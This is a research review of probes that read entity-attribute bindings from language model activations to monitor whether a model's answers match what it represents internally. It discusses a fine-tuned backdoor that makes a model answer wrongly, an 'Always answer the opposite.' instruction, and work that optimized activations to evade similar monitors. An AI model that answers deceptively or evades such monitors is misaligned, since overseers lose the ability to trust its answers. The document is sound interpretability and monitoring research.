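Take the text "Ann is a nurse and lives in Peru. Pete is a chef and lives in Singapore." The domain probes should detect two names, two occupations and two countries, and nothing at the other words. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the binding subspace has only two dimensions, with weights of 4 and 1, and that Ann's coordinates are (1, 1) and Pete's are (−1, 1).

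| Attribute | Coordinates | Score with Ann | Score with Pete | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1.1, 1.0) | 5.4 | −3.4 | Ann |
| Peru | (0.9, 0.8) | 4.4 | −2.8 | Ann |
| chef | (−1.0, 0.9) | −3.1 | 4.9 | Pete |
| Singapore | (−0.8, 1.1) | −2.1 | 4.3 | Pete |

For nurse and Ann, the score is 4 · 1.1 · 1 + 1 · 1.0 · 1 = 5.4. The method outputs four statements: Ann works as a nurse, Ann lives in Peru, Pete works as a chef, and Pete lives in Singapore. The score doesn't show whether Ann lives in Peru or was born there. The method infers the relation from the kind of attribute, which works only because the texts never mention two countries for one person.

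### How accurate the lists are

Feng and colleagues tested the probes on template sentences, on short stories that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact and restricted its answers to the same lists of words. They repeated the tests after each of two attempts to make the model answer wrongly. In one, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite." before the text. In the other, they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, as a hidden *backdoor* might.

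An exact match requires all six correct statements and no others. The Jaccard index gives partial credit by dividing the number of correct statements by the number of distinct statements in the two lists combined.

| Text | Model's answers, exact match | Model's answers, Jaccard | Probes, exact match | Probes, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
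| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Templates, "opposite" instruction | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stories, "opposite" instruction | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, "opposite" instruction | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Spanish, backdoor | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

The Jaccard figures look better than they are because the useful range of the index starts at about 0.3 instead of 0. A method that recognizes all six attributes but pairs only half of them correctly gets three statements right. Its statements and the correct ones together include nine different statements, so its index is 3/9, or 0.33. The probes scored between 0.29 and 0.33 when a random subspace replaced the binding subspace.

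The exact-match scores make the pairing look worse than it is. The four domain probes found the right set of words in 85% to 99% of the stories. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68% of stories and 35% of Spanish texts. The full method got 55% and 26%, so most of its failures probably come from missing a word rather than pairing words wrongly. The food probe did worst in Spanish, where it was right 58% of the time.

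The probes learned their directions only from templates, but the researchers chose the domain probes' thresholds using separate samples of the stories and translations.

### Gender stereotypes and a second monitor

The third test of unfaithful answers involves stereotypes. A text might say that a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, and that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. A biased model may answer "male" when asked for the CEO's gender. The probes instead compare the binding score between "CEO" and "male" with the score between "CEO" and "female".

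Dai and colleagues used this test in 2026 to compare their grid-based method with the Hessian-based one. Their method reads an entity index from the activation at "female" instead of scoring pairs of tokens. An index of 1 means the nurse and 2 means the CEO. Dai and colleagues estimated the numbers in the first two rows from the earlier paper's bar charts.

| Method | Text fits the stereotype | Text contradicts it |
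|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Hessian-based probes | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Grid-based probes | 0.95 | 0.94 |

With 400 test texts, the difference between 0.93 and 0.95 could easily be chance. The difference between 0.83 and 0.94 is too large for that, but the two methods were prepared with different texts. Both were applied to Tulu-2-13B and the same kind of test text. Dai and colleagues fitted their projection on texts from the test's own template, with other words filled in. The Hessian search used only simple statements about names and countries, which included none of the test's occupations, genders or indirect links through a country.

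The grid-based method's better score may therefore come from training on the right kind of sentence. The test also uses only the entity index, so it provides no evidence that adding a relation index improves the monitor. A fairer comparison would fit both methods on names and countries and then apply them to the texts about gender.

### Does the model know better than it answers?

Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text accurately internally but give answers that don't match that representation. The three tests support this conclusion to different degrees.

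The "opposite" instruction is the weakest evidence. It tells the model to change its answer, which does not require it to process the text differently. We should therefore expect the bindings to survive, just as we would expect a person given the same instruction to still understand the text. The result is still useful for monitoring because it shows that this instruction did not disrupt the probes.

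The backdoor is a better test because it changes the model's weights. The Jaccard index of 0.68 is well above the 0.29 that a random subspace gives on ordinary Spanish texts, so much of the binding information survived. But exact matches fell from 0.26 to 0.09, so some of it was either lost or moved to where it could no longer be read with the probes.

When the text contradicted a stereotype about gender and occupation, the probes of the model's internal state lost about 10 points, while the model's answers lost 44. Feng and colleagues infer that bias affects both how the model binds gender to occupation and how it later answers. If the two methods' scores are comparable, most of the bias seems to enter when the model answers.

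A probe can also outperform a model's answers because the model favors one answer too strongly. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" every time it had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Its accuracy was exactly 50%, yet the difference between its logits for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones well, with a score of 0.887. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%, so the information had reached the output despite the constant "yes". In the test on stereotypes, Feng and colleagues found that correcting for a general preference for "male" or "female" made little difference. For the backdoored model, they did not report a comparison with the logits.

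It can also be misleading to say that a model "knows" a decoded binding, because the binding reflects only what the text says. If a prompt states that Poland's capital is London, a perfect binding monitor should report London as the capital. The monitor can catch a model misreporting a document, but it can't establish whether the model treats the document's claims as true.

### What the probe learned to recognize

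A probe can also learn the wrong property if two properties always coincide in its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows this for probes meant to detect truth. If every training context prescribes the same relation between the truth and the model's answer, a probe cannot learn to tell the two apart. In the paper's main example, a probe trained on contexts in which the relation varies recovered the truth perfectly.

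For bindings, that property is usually order, including in the sentences used for the Hessian search. Feng and colleagues separated order from binding with texts that introduce Alice and Bob together, then give the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". Random pairing would get both countries right 25% of the time, and pairing by order would never get both right. The probes got both right in 44% of texts, so the subspace seems to carry both the order and the binding that the text states. The probes did well on the four other arrangements the researchers tested, including one where the second country comes before its resident's name.

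In 78% of their failures on these texts, the probes assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring each person to have a different country raised accuracy from 44% to 76%. An extra vector c shared by every country's activation could partly explain this. It would raise Alice's score with each country by d(Alice, c) and Bob's by d(Bob, c), so the probes may assign both countries to the person with the larger increase. If each person must have exactly one country, both possible pairings gain the same total, d(Alice, c) + d(Bob, c), so c doesn't affect which pairing scores higher.

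Such offsets are a concern because Dai and colleagues found grids that shift from one subject to another. The Hessian-based method works fairly well despite this, since a subspace found from names and countries also paired people with foods and jobs almost perfectly on templates. Its closed vocabulary is a more serious problem. A monitor built to detect 14 occupations will miss a person in any other job, and the list it produces won't show that anything is missing. Feng and colleagues present the method as a first step that could be extended with more domain probes and relations. The method is also limited by the number of entities, because with three people the scores no longer clearly separated the second from the third.

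A failed probe doesn't show that a binding is absent. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe that compared activations with arbitrary labels could not reliably identify even labels stated in the prompt, although other probes read the model's choice with about 97% to 100% accuracy. The paper concludes that such a probe's failure on less obvious information can't be interpreted. A binding monitor likewise needs to be tested on facts that the model demonstrably uses.

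### Does the model use the decoded binding?

If a monitor correctly decodes that Ann lives in Peru, the activations contain enough information to connect Ann to Peru. The model may still get its own answer from somewhere else, as Bogdan and Lindsey found with traits they could decode from the next character's tokens.

To test whether a model uses a decoded binding, one can edit the binding and see whether the answer changes to match. Ravulapalli and Chadha describe a good result as one in which changing one entity's value changes the answer about that entity as predicted and leaves the other bindings unchanged.

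Feng and colleagues ran such a check on texts with three people and three countries. At every layer, they swapped two people's activations within the 50-dimensional subspace. They then asked the model about all three people and reported the lowest of the three accuracies, so an edit that disturbed the third person would lower the score. The swaps worked, including those involving the third person, even though the search for the subspace had used only two people. A subspace trained directly to swap the first two people failed to swap the second and third.

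This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace for names, but the evidence for the monitor as a whole has two gaps. First, the monitor reads both names and countries with U, but the exchanges for countries used a different set of directions, V, so they don't test the countries' coordinates in U. The researchers chose U because they think the two kinds of label match in layer 15 and diverge later. Second, the exchanges used ordinary texts, where the model answers correctly, but the argument about unfaithful answers depends on texts where the model answers incorrectly.

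The same exchange in the backdoored model would address the second gap. Suppose Ann is a nurse, Pete is a chef, and the model has learned never to give the right answer. If it looks up the binding to avoid the right answer, exchanging the labels should make it avoid "chef" for Ann and allow it to answer "nurse". If it still avoids "nurse", its false answers don't depend on the decoded binding.

Even a monitor that passes this check could fail against a model under pressure to evade it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) cites work that optimized activations to evade broadly similar monitors. Their detection rate fell to zero while the harmful behaviour continued.

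### Evidence from newer models

Feng and colleagues tested their monitor only on Tulu-2-13B and Llama-2-13B-chat, both from 2023, and the comparison with the grid-based method also used Tulu-2-13B. Dawlah and colleagues come closest to a test on a recent large model. They studied Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, using sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. The binding is between a person and a role, either the one who acts or the one acted on.

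The main question was whether a method called the *Jacobian lens* can reveal these roles. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction that makes the model more likely to say that word later. The most active directions give a readable list of concepts. At the end of the sentence, a probe on the full activation identified the role with 98% to 99% accuracy, but a probe on the part captured by the lens reached only 57% to 59%, where chance is 50%. A probe on a random subspace of the same size did slightly better. A monitor based on this lens would therefore miss most of the role information in the activations.

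The 98% figure applies only to pairs of people in the probe's training data. A probe trained on two pairs, such as doctor and nurse, and tested on a third was 28% accurate at the end of the sentence, well below chance, and between 59% and 64% accurate at the person's own token. The probe had apparently learned how each pair of words behaves more than a general direction for "the one who acts". A monitor would need the general direction in order to work on people it had not seen before.

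Their causal tests are harder to interpret. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing activations along a fitted direction changed how readily the model named a person as the one who acted, and pushing the opposite way reversed the effect. But the pushes changed the difference between the two roles no more than pushes along the direction for someone not in the sentence. This is unsurprising, because the researchers fitted the direction to favour one person's name as the answer, whatever that person's role. The edits may also have been too weak, since in a separate check they failed to replace one person with another in any of the three models.

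In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active lens directions at the person's token lowered accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on a question that didn't depend on roles stayed at 92%. Removing random directions caused almost no loss specific to roles. In the other two models, removing the lens directions caused no clear loss specific to roles. Gemma-3-27B-IT therefore depends on the part of the activation that the lens captures, even though a probe can hardly read the roles from it.

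No published work appears to show all three of these results together in a recent large model: a monitor decodes a binding, an edit to that binding changes only the predicted answer, and both still work when the model answers unfaithfully. Dawlah and colleagues suggest starting by copying in the activation from the sentence with the roles reversed and using its effect to judge how strong an edit has to be.
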